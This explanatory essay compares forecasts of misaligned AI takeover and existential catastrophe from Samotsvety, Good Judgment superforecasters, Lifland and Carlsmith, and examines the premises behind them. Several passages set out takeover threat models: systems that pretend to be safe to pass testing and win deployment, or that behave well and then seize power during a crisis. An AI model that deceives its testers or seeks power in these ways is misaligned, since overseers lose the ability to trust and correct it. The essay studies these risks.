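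Dividing one pooled forecast by another would give only an approximate result even if the dates and definitions matched. In an invented example, one forecaster gives TAI a 99% chance and takeover 90%, while another gives them 50% and 5%. Their individual chances of takeover given TAI are therefore 91% and 10%, which pool to 51% using the geometric mean of odds. Pooling their original forecasts first gives 41% for takeover and 91% for TAI, and dividing these gives 45%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the order of pooling and dividing, and it is nearly as large as the one in Samotsvety's answers.

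Trimming also makes the answers harder to compare, because Lifland may have dropped different people's forecasts for the takeover question than for the TAI question. The published answers don't contradict each other, but readers can't tell from them how much of the risk the group attributed to each kind of catastrophe.

### What the 25% hides

The most sceptical of the eleven forecasters put the odds at about 32 to 1 against a takeover, and the most worried put them at nearly 11 to 1 in favour, which is a difference of about 350 times. On existential catastrophe, the answers ranged from 4% to 98%, a difference of almost 1,200 times when expressed as odds.

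Many different sets of answers could produce a pooled figure of 25%. All nine forecasters in the middle could have said something close to 25%, or they could have split into two camps, with five at 10% and four at 57%. With that split, the median of all eleven forecasts would have been 10%, and every forecaster would have been at least 15 points away from 25%, so it would be wrong to read 25% as the group's shared view.

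Lifland said that in a few cases one or two forecasts at each end were outliers and the rest were fairly close together. He didn't say whether takeover was one of these cases. The published figures show broad agreement on AGI by 2100. Nobody went above 80% and the pooled answer was 73%, so at most three of the middle nine forecasts can have been 60% or less. The members disagreed much more about what AI would do than about whether AGI would arrive this century.

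Individual forecasters can also be very uncertain about their own numbers. Lifland put the probability of takeover at 35%, but wrote that he could see himself ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion. Carlsmith wrote in his report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. Some of the spread among the eleven may therefore reflect the day each person answered, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 3% to 91.5%.

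### Lifland's case for 35%

Samotsvety published no group rationale with these forecasts. Lifland said he might add one in a later post, but Samotsvety's list of its projects includes the forecasts without a separate explanation. Lifland explained his personal estimate in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about the moral importance of future generations. MacAskill had estimated about a 3% chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century, which Lifland thought was far too low.

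Lifland took Carlsmith's six premises, moved the deadline from 2070 to 2100, and assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first. The last column of the table shows the running product of his probabilities.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Lifland's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85% | 68% |
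| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive | 75% | 51% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 90% | 46% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 80% | 37% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

He first published 40%, then found that he had multiplied the six numbers incorrectly. The 35% is slightly mislabelled as a forecast of takeover, because it includes the last premise. His estimate for a takeover of any kind is the 37% in the row above.

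His 80% for the technology is close to the group's 81% for TAI. He relied partly on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it might take to develop TAI. One of its most conservative assumptions is that developers would have to copy natural selection, using as much computation as all animals in history performed. Even then, the report gave TAI a 50% chance by 2100, and Lifland treated this as a soft lower limit. He added that AI was already speeding up AI research a little, by helping to design chips and write code, and that 80 years was a long time to improve the methods. He also allowed for the possibility that this whole view was wrong.

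On incentives, he argued that more general and agent-like systems had so far been more useful, and he expected this advantage to grow. On alignment, he compared humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run their company. The child can't easily judge which candidates are honest, and the candidates know far more about the job. He mainly hoped that weaker AI systems, which don't meet the APS definition, could do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe, but he was unsure how far this would go.

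Lifland thought that once companies deployed one misaligned system, they would probably deploy many, because whatever made the first one hard to align would affect the others. He thought great damage was then almost inevitable, because the systems would become more numerous and capable.

He gave the next step 80% because he thought few systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had made the same argument when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. Lifland thought the argument could fail if a very large accident alerted people to the danger, or if killing everyone turned out to be extremely difficult.

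This argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Years might then pass between the first trillion-dollar accident and the first system able to take over, which would give governments time to respond. AI could also cause a trillion dollars of damage without coming close to controlling the world's armies, factories and power stations. Lifland's 80% therefore depends on how fast he expected AI to improve, which he did not spell out at this step.

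He thought a takeover would almost certainly be a catastrophe because an AI system could have a vast range of goals, and fully pursuing most of them would produce a world with almost nothing that humans value. MacAskill considered it an open question how good or bad a civilisation run by AI systems would be.

Reviews of Carlsmith's report also influenced Lifland. He found those by Soares and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo most convincing, and they were among the most pessimistic. Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, and Kokotajlo at 65%. One point that stayed with Lifland was Soares's claim that a dangerous system may not even need to look very safe, because developers under pressure will persuade themselves that it is safe. Soares expected the world to handle AI about as competently as it had handled COVID-19.

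Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in the final estimate. Lifland's last five probabilities are equivalent to giving each step about 85%. Someone who shares his 80% for the technology but is nearly undecided about each of the other five steps, giving each 52%, arrives at a 3% chance of takeover, which was both MacAskill's estimate and the lowest in Samotsvety's survey.

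### What the more sceptical members may have thought

In its January 2023 update, Samotsvety mentioned that some of its forecasters still gave substantial weight to more sceptical ways of estimating when AGI will arrive. One was Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If n years have passed without success, the rule gives the chance of success within the next m years as

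1 − (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The field of artificial intelligence began at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 66 years before 2022. With that starting point, the rule gives AGI a 23% chance within 20 years and a 54% chance by 2100, well below the group's estimates of 32% and 73%. The result depends on the starting year chosen, and the rule doesn't account for any evidence about how AI is progressing.

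Some members also used "semi-informative priors", which add limited outside information to this kind of reasoning, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed. Beckstead considered Tom Davidson's 2021 report the best version of this approach. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

Leibowich was hopeful for a different reason. He didn't think ever more advanced AI was inevitable, and compared it with nuclear weapons, which countries have largely agreed not to use. He thought countries could put an international treaty limiting AI capabilities in place within a year or two if they wanted to. The public alarm about GPT-4 had made him more optimistic. Failing that, he suggested international rules to keep AGI away from weapons of mass destruction, though he expected this to be much harder once the systems were intelligent enough. Samotsvety did not publish individual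 answers, so it is unclear whether he was one of its sceptics in 2022.

Doubts about when AGI will arrive can't explain the lowest forecast for takeover, which was 3%. Replacing the group's 81% for TAI with the 54% from Laplace's law, while keeping the 31% chance of takeover given TAI, still gives about 17%. Nobody in the group put TAI by 2100 below 45%, so whoever gave takeover 3% must have thought the chance of takeover given TAI was less than 7%.

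## What did Good Judgment's superforecasters estimate?

In May 2023, the median probability that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%. Samotsvety's most sceptical member gave an estimate within the superforecasters' usual range, although the superforecasters answered a narrower question with an earlier deadline. Of the 21 superforecasters who had reviewed Carlsmith's report in September 2022, only five gave a plain figure above 3%, and a sixth wrote "20% or around 0%". Good Judgment listed ten of the 21 as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

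The table compares the final medians with the probabilities Carlsmith gave in April 2021. The running products show how the overall probability shrinks at each step.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
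| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures: some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
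| Published overall figure | 5% | | 1% | |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not announce new values for the premises. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore less than a tenth of his current one and a fifth of the one in the table.

### Agreement up to the first disaster

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises. Together, their medians imply a 42% chance that by 2070 people will have strong reasons to build APS systems and great difficulty making them safe, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. An automated summary posted under *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* listed alignment difficulty among the premises they had rated lower than Carlsmith did, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out the mistake.

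Some of this difference may come from timing, since the superforecasters finished two years after Carlsmith and could see what GPT-4 could do. But Carlsmith had specific reasons for going no higher than 40% on alignment. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers can monitor it and limit what it can do. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also remove much of the problem, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many of the unsafe systems that remained. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it.

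The two estimates are close again after the fourth premise. Carlsmith's numbers give a 14% chance that misaligned AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' medians give about 10%. People who have heard only the 1% figure would probably not guess that the same forecasts imply this 10% chance.

The large disagreement is about what happens next. Carlsmith thought there was a 40% chance that power-seeking on this scale would grow until humanity had permanently lost control, while the superforecasters' median was 5%. This premise alone makes their product eight times smaller than his. High-impact failures reduce it by a further factor of 2.6 and the last premise by 2.4, while the first three premises increase it by a factor of 2. The net effect is

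(2.6 × 8 × 2.4) / 2 ≈ 25

which is the ratio of Carlsmith's 5.1% to the superforecasters' 0.2%. If they had agreed with him about disempowerment and nothing else, their product would have been 1.7%.

### From 0.2% to 1%

Multiplying medians can give a figure that no forecaster holds. Here the product is a fifth of the median answer for the whole chain, but it can also be larger. In September 2022, the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, while the median answer for the whole chain was 0.3%.

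Carlsmith published the individual forecasts from that first round, so readers can check each person's arithmetic. Of the eighteen superforecasters who gave a plain overall figure, thirteen matched the product of their six probabilities, allowing for rounding. One gave 12% when the product was 16%. For another, Carlsmith averaged two sets of forecasts, so the product and the overall figure need not match.

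The other three gave overall estimates higher than the product of their probabilities for the premises, and all three were among the five most worried people in the group. The highest estimate, 15%, came from an AI expert whose probabilities multiply to 0.4%. A non-expert gave 5%, with a product of 2.8%.

The last of the three, another AI expert, also gave 5%, although that person's premises multiply to just 0.007%. For the final three premises, the instructions asked for the chance of serious failures if alignment is difficult, the chance of disempowerment if those failures happen, and the chance that disempowerment is a catastrophe. The forecaster answered 7%, 5% and 6%. These look much more like probabilities for the three events without assuming the earlier premises, a mistake that critics of multi-step forecasts warn about. That would explain why the overall answer is also 5%.

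If several forecasters misread the conditions, the medians for the later premises are too low, and so is the 0.2%. The direct answers are less affected, because a forecaster can give a sensible overall figure even after misreading a condition, so the 1% better summarizes what the group believed.

### Which steps the reviewers doubted

In September 2022, superforecasters who knew AI well were no more worried about AI catastrophe than the others. The table shows the median for each group, excluding answers that were not plain numbers.

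| Premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The AI experts thought alignment would be harder, but they thought it less likely that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. With about ten people in each group, a few different answers could change these medians a lot. Still, there is no sign in them that the low overall figure came from people who knew too little about AI.

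Seven of the 21 forecasters put the chance of disempowerment at 1% or less, for very different reasons. One non-expert gave only a 5% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but took the later dangers seriously. If that person had been certain about the technology, their total would have been 2.4%, higher than the final median. One AI expert was certain that there would be incentives to build APS systems and that alignment would be difficult, yet gave serious failures a one in 100,000 chance.

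The most worried non-expert, whose overall estimate was 12%, was certain that alignment would be difficult and that serious failures would follow, but gave humanity an 80% chance of keeping control. Only three of the 21 forecasters gave disempowerment as high a probability as Carlsmith had. One of them, an AI expert, put it at 70% but had an overall estimate of 7.7%, mainly because they gave serious failures only a 30% chance.

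### Could AI systems take control from everyone?

Carlsmith thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, more than about which considerations people had in mind. The main considerations at the two steps where the superforecasters were most sceptical appear in his own report and in comments from its earlier reviewers, who were philosophers, AI researchers and others whom Good Judgment had not named superforecasters.

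Carlsmith had two other reasons, besides the warning that smaller failures would give, to think that misaligned systems might never do a trillion dollars of damage. First, the systems might have limited abilities or plan only for the short term. Second, companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid such an expensive mistake, including profit, regulation and their own safety.

He still gave this premise 65%, because he was already assuming that unsafe systems are tempting to deploy. The least careful developers would deploy them, and their competitors would feel pressure to follow. He compared the situation to climate change, which governments have still not solved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. One anonymous reviewer, who gave the premise 10%, thought the comparison misleading because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will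 be able to build APS systems.

Permanently disempowering humanity is much harder than causing great damage. A system that outperforms every human expert at some important tasks may still be weaker than all human institutions combined, especially if those institutions have trustworthy AI of their own. It would have to hide from governments, banks and the companies that run data centres. It would need more computing power to grow, and the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Inventing new weapons could require laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. Other misaligned systems might compete with it for the same resources.

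Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earlier reviewers, put disempowerment at 20%, largely for such reasons. He expected good computer security, control over computing power and help from other AI systems to make correction fairly easy, unless AI improved explosively or many systems together deceived people for a long time. David Thorstad, a philosopher, doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent and put the premise at 0.5%.

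The case for a high probability begins with software's advantages over people. Copies of the same system may coordinate better than any human organisation. They do not need food or clean air and cannot catch diseases. Threats of retaliation may not deter them, since there may be no obvious place to strike. They might also behave well for years after deployment, then seek power when another crisis has weakened the institutions that could stop them. They could gain much of their power through ordinary business, such as selling useful goods and services. Kokotajlo, one of the most pessimistic reviewers, gave this premise 95%.

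Many AI systems competing with each other could disempower humanity without any one of them conquering the world. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the planet, even though no single person or institution rules over them.

People could also end up somewhere between recovery and total defeat, sharing power with the systems because they cannot remove them or will not accept the consequences of doing so. Carlsmith thought this would be dire and probably unstable, but the fifth premise would be false as long as people kept some of their power. A forecaster could therefore expect a terrible outcome and still give disempowerment a low probability.

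The deadline also lowers the probabilities for these two premises. If developers first build APS systems in 2060, the failures, the struggle for control and humanity's final defeat must all happen within ten years to count.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate exercise that points to similar doubts, in which people concerned about AI risk held discussions with sceptics. The most important questions for the sceptics were whether lethal technologies would be developed and whether AI systems would show harmful power-seeking. The concerned group's most important questions were mainly about alignment, which Good Judgment's superforecasters already expected to be difficult.

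### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

The superforecasters' median for the last premise was 40%, down from 76.5% before the discussion. Few of them were near 40% in the first round. Of the twenty who gave a plain number, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. With the group split like this, the median can move a long way if a few people change sides or join.

The premise assumes that nearly all of humanity has lost power for good. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI systems will then run the planet, be conscious and enjoy their lives, and that a few million people will live comfortably without any say in the future. One thinks this would destroy most of what makes the future valuable, while the other thinks a flourishing machine civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. They could give the premise probabilities of 98% and 5% without disagreeing about any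 facts, and no observation could settle the matter.

The definition allows both answers. Ord, whose definition Carlsmith followed, says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. In that case, a good future run by AI systems might fulfil humanity's potential. Carlsmith also told readers they could use a different definition if they preferred, so the superforecasters may not all have been judging the same thing.

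Part of the premise is still a factual question about what the systems would want. Carlsmith argued that intelligence need not lead to good goals, using the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win or to reduce poverty. He was more open to the idea that intelligent systems would cooperate because cooperation benefits everyone, but thought it unwise to rely on this when the systems would be much more powerful than the people they were dealing with.

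Earlier reviewers gave other grounds for optimism. Aschenbrenner put the last premise at 50%, because he thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might be better than human ones. The philosopher Christian Tarsney put it at 80%. He thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans should have handed over power but refused.

Carlsmith agreed that it might eventually be right to share power with conscious AI systems. He objected to systems forcing this on people before they understood what was at stake. He gave the premise 95%, but admitted he had not thought about it very much.

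Forecasters' ethical views don't easily explain every low answer. One AI expert gave the premise 0.1%. To believe that, the expert would have to be almost certain that a world run by AI systems that had seized power would turn out well. The expert may instead have forgotten to assume that the disempowerment had happened.

Samotsvety's question covers any takeover, whether or not the result is good, so a comparison with it should leave out the last premise. The superforecasters' medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%. Dividing their overall 1% by their 40% for the last premise instead gives 2.5%. Both figures are rough and far below Samotsvety's 25%, though Samotsvety's question also allowed thirty more years.

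### The questions about AGI

In the second part of the project, Good Judgment asked when AGI would exist and whether losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its potential. The wording closely follows Beckstead's prize questions, so readers can compare the answers with his and Samotsvety's.

| Question | Beckstead, September 2022 | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
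|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 (Samotsvety: within 20 years) | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 1 January 2070 | not given | not asked | 40% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI exists by 2070 | 15% | 38% | 6% |

On the last question, the superforecasters and Beckstead counted only catastrophes from a loss of control, while Samotsvety counted every kind of AI catastrophe. Only the superforecasters' estimate had a deadline, the year 2200. An argument that moved Beckstead to the superforecasters' 6% would have won $500,000, because he had set the threshold at 7%.

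This is also the closest the two teams came to answering the same question. Samotsvety's probability is about six times the superforecasters', while the headline figures, 25% and 1%, differ by a factor of 25.

The superforecasters' medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance of catastrophe if that happens, which multiply to an overall risk of about 2.4%. This is again a product of medians, so it is only approximate, and it leaves out any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. Their medians also imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. If the 6% applied to that period too, the total would be 3.6%.

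The 2.4% is higher than the 1% from Carlsmith's premises but doesn't contradict it, because it covers another 130 years. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 12% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and a further 28% chance that it arrives by 2070. If AGI does arrive by 2070, it will therefore most likely have existed for less than 27 years by then, which may be too short for a loss of control to become permanent. Similarly, in the discussions between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the two groups disagreed less about longer periods.

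The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI only 40%, a gap that is harder to explain. The bar for an APS system is lower, so such systems could exist well before AI that can do nearly every job. Carlsmith accepted that the two answers were compatible but was not sure the definitions differed enough to justify such a large gap.

Other superforecasters thought AGI much less likely. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters surveyed after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, using a definition close to Beckstead's. They gave only a 3.8% chance that world output in some year before 2070 would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Replacing Good Judgment's 40% with their 13%, while keeping the 6% chance of catastrophe given AGI, lowers the overall risk from AGI developed by 2070 from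 2.4% to 0.8%.

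## What have teams forecast for the next ten years?

In October 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated how likely various causes were to kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They put AI at about 10%. A million deaths is a much smaller disaster than extinction or a takeover, but it is easier to define, and everyone will know by late 2034 whether it happened.

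### A million deaths in one year

Samotsvety (2024) counted only direct deaths. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the results, and Lifland were two of the seven forecasters. Forecasters skipped questions that interested them less, so the number of answers varies by question. The table shows some of the sixteen causes.

| Cause | Probability | Lowest and highest | Answers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% | 5 |
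| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% | 6 |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% | 4 |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% | 4 |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | 6 |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | 3 |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | not given | calculated from a model |

The six answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Sempere combined them with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 9.7%. Unlike Lifland in 2022, he didn't trim the extremes. The median of the same answers is 13% and their plain average is 17%.

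The table probably includes one more forecaster than the listed answers do, both for war and for a third world war. The five listed answers for war combine to 25%, but the table gives 23%. The lowest listed answer is 20%, while the table's range starts at 18%, and adding an answer of 18% lowers the combined figure to 23%. Similarly, adding a 5% answer for a third world war lowers the combined figure from 15% to 12%.

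For pandemics and wars, the forecasters could start from history. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past century that met the threshold: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is

1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 ≈ 33.5%

The group's forecast was lower, at 22%, partly because medicine has improved and the world learned something from COVID-19. One forecaster took the 21.5% for war directly from death rates between 1400 and 2000.

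AI has no such history, and even forecasts based on a long history can depend heavily on judgment. Sempere's first estimate for volcanoes, based on eruptions over the past two thousand years, was 1.5% to 5% per decade. His second, based on how often large eruptions occur and how likely they are to hit a populated area, was 0.09% to 0.48%. He settled on 0.2% to 2%.

The exercise was also fairly quick. Someone replying in the forum discussion of *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* called the exercise "pretty casual" in some ways and said one could easily imagine a version with ten or a hundred times more effort.

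### What counts as an AI catastrophe?

An event counts under every cause that fits it, so deaths from an AI-invented biological weapon used in a world war would count under three causes. Because the probabilities overlap, adding them doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would also count as a biological weapon, and the group gave all biological weapons together only 2.2%. Unless the three people who answered that question were unusually optimistic, most of the 10% for AI must come from something other than such attacks.

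For one forecaster, much of it came from war. This person gave a 40% chance that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would exist within ten years. If it did, they put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70%, counting wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover. If it didn't, they still gave 20%. The total is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

which matches the highest of the six answers. A comment under war uses the same 40% for superintelligence, followed by a 60% chance of a deadly war if it arrives and 25% if it doesn't. That comes to 39%, close to the highest answer for war. The same person's view of superintelligence probably pushed up both results.

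Another comment shows that the forecasters weren't sure whether to count wars caused by AI under AI. Suppose China invades Taiwan, partly to control its chip factories, both sides use drones that choose their own targets, and two million people die. One forecaster might blame AI for all the deaths and another for none, even if they agreed on every fact about the war. Some of the gap between 1% and 40% could come from this ambiguity.

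One forecaster wrote that their estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric average. That would give about 2%, which is one of the six answers.

Others started from Metaculus forecasts. One comment cites these as a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of that risk falling by 2035. That implies about a 2.5% chance by 2035 of a disaster that kills more than 800 million people. Two of the six forecasters put the chance of AI causing even a million deaths below 2.5%, so they must have been considerably more sceptical than Metaculus.

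### From a million deaths to extinction

Samotsvety calls these events precursors of existential risk. A precursor could lead to something worse, for instance if a war destroyed the governments that were keeping dangerous AI under control, but most would not. A million deaths is about 0.012% of the world's population, and the pandemics that crossed this threshold did not come close to ending civilisation.

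The 10% includes wars in which people stay in charge throughout, and it excludes a takeover that kills few people. It is therefore not the ten-year share of the group's 25% for a misaligned takeover by 2100. Someone who expects a sudden takeover in the 2040s with no earlier accidents could give a very low probability for the next ten years and a very high one for the century.

The main advantage of the nearer question is that people will be able to score it. We can already score one of Samotsvety's forecasts, from October 2022, which gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.16², or about 0.026. A forecast of 2% would have scored better, at 0.0004, but we can't tell from this one result which forecast was more reasonable, because an event with a 16% chance usually doesn't happen.

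The AI question has the same problem. Suppose someone starts out trusting the forecaster who said 1% and the one who said 40% equally. If no AI catastrophe happens by late 2034, that will be only weak evidence for the sceptic, who gave that outcome a 99% chance while the other forecaster gave it 60%. The person should then put 99 / (99 + 60), or about 62%, on the sceptic being the better guide. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, and the person should then put about 98% on the more worried forecaster.

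Scoring the forecasts for all sixteen causes would help a little more. Their probabilities add up to about 98%, so the group expected roughly one of them to cross the threshold by 2034. If none did, or if five did, we would learn something about how well the group judges large disasters in general, but less about how well it judges AI.

Putting nearer and more distant questions to the same people would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, and the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. Well before anyone knows the answer to the last question, the outcomes of the first two could show which forecasters understand AI risk.

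### Sentinel

Sempere also wanted the list of causes to help Sentinel, a team that watches for emerging catastrophes and tries to respond to them. He founded it with Rai Sur, an engineer who had worked on AI at Microsoft. Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel funding memo* (2024) records a first grant of $10,000 in March 2024. By August the team had four forecasters, all members of Samotsvety, so Sentinel's forecasts are not a fully independent check on that group's. Its forecasters also had ties to the Swift Centre and to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks.

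Each week, Sentinel's software collects millions of news items and uses language models to pick out the ones that might matter. The forecasters then discuss these and publish probabilities in a newsletter. If they think a catastrophe may be coming, they first alert a separate group of volunteers with skills such as software and logistics, then the public. Sempere and Sur give the example of someone using persuasive AI on a large scale to make people evacuate a city. In that case, the volunteers might build tools to detect the messages, or collect the arguments being used so that others could answer them.

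Sentinel chooses to forecast over weeks and months. Sempere and Sur argue that some people can predict extremely well over such periods, whereas plans based on distant risks can go wrong for years before anyone finds out. Sentinel looks for events that might come before an AI takeover, rather than asking whether one will happen by 2100.

In April 2026, the forecasters considered how more capable AI might affect computer security. The AI company Anthropic had said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and banks in Britain and Germany were examining the risks. Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. The forecasters knew of three precedents, the early-2000s email viruses Klez, Sobig and Mydoom.

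They also gave a 1.6% chance of an attack after which the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would close at least 27% lower within ten trading days. Even the $15 billion attack would cause only about 1.5% of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Neither question requires the attack to involve AI, so a "yes" would not by itself show that the forecasters were right about AI.

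A forecast about jobs has the same difficulty. On 22 December 2025, the forecasters gave a 5.7% chance that US unemployment would rise above 10% at some point in 2026 (Sentinel, 2026). That forecast would come true whether the rise was caused by an ordinary recession or by AI replacing workers. None of the three forecasts has reached its deadline yet.

Sentinel's political forecasts can often be checked much sooner. On 24 November 2025, its forecasters gave Nicolás Maduro a 51% chance of still being president of Venezuela at the end of March. A week later, they gave a 69% chance that he would be out of power by then, and by 5 January the United States had captured him. Forecasters can learn a lot from such fast feedback, but mostly about politics and war.

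Speed also produces errors. In its brief of 16 February 2026, Sentinel gave a 69% chance that the United States would strike Iran before April but a 48% chance that it would before July. The second number can't be lower than the first, because any strike before April is also before July. Sentinel may have swapped the two numbers, since its forecasts a week later were 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June.

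### The Swift Centre

The forecaster Michael Story founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a nonprofit in London, in 2022. The EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* lists $2 million in funding from the Future Fund, which offered the AI prizes that year. In a passage reproduced in *Swift Centre For Applied Forecasting*, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that the money came through one of the experts the fund had authorised to start organisations on its behalf.

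The Swift Centre, whose panel combines Good Judgment superforecasters with people from the financial industry, does not appear to have published an estimate of the probability of human extinction or takeover by AI. UnHerd's *Swift Centre Forecasters* lists forecasts on war between India and Pakistan, Russian use of nuclear weapons and the spread of monkeypox. Reletter's *Swift Centre* shows that the centre's newsletter had reached 24 issues by late 2024, and that the latest covered coal consumption and the British and American elections.

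The Swift Centre's method could still be useful for such questions. The Centre often asks what would follow from a particular event or decision, so its clients can compare options. In an invented example, forecasters might give a 4% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people by 2035 if governments require licences for the most capable models, and 6% if they don't. A minister deciding whether to introduce licences would learn more from that difference than from a single figure of 5%.

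However, the gap may not measure the effect of the licences. Governments might introduce them only after a serious accident, and in that case licences would be a sign that AI had already proved dangerous. Forecasters could then reasonably put the risk at 8% with licences and 5% without, even if they thought licences reduced it. To avoid this, question writers have to specify why the government acts or ask about a decision it is about to make.

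Governments will either introduce the licences or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. With a small panel, the gap between the forecasts may depend heavily on one person. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters considered an agreement among US states to choose the president by national popular vote. They put the chance of civil war by 2030 at 2% if the agreement gained enough states to take effect and survived until the 2028 election, and at 1.6% if not. Sempere noted that one forecaster had gone from 2.5% to 7%.

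## How have the teams revised their numbers?

In January 2023, Samotsvety revised its forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It does not appear to have published a new group estimate of the chance of a misaligned takeover since September 2022, when its estimate was 25%. Good Judgment's superforecasters revised their answers to all of Carlsmith's questions between September 2022 and May 2023. Since then, the most detailed revisions have come from Lifland, a member of Samotsvety who now forecasts with a different team.

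### Samotsvety's update of January 2023

Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for new forecasts to use in a literature review. Members met on 21 January 2023, and Samotsvety published eight people's answers.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year by which AGI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
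| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Combined | 30% | 63% | 82% | 2041 |

The combined probabilities use the geometric mean of odds, while 2041 is a simple average of the eight years. F8 and F9 make that average later, and the median year is 2038.

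In September the group had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. It described these as "a bit lower" than its new forecasts, which is fair for 2100 but understates the change in the 20-year forecast. A straight line between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 51% by late 2042, when the 20 years end. The same method gives about 36% for F9, the forecaster most sceptical about AGI by 2050, which is still above the group's September figure.

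David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to Epoch's review, described another way of combining them in a comment on Samotsvety's forum post. He fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then pooled the curves. This gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, close to the group's own result, but an 89% chance by 2100, compared with the group's 82%. His type of curve assumes that AGI arrives eventually, which probably explains the difference. Two of the forecasters, F1 and F6, both thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it never would, because some other catastrophe would come first.

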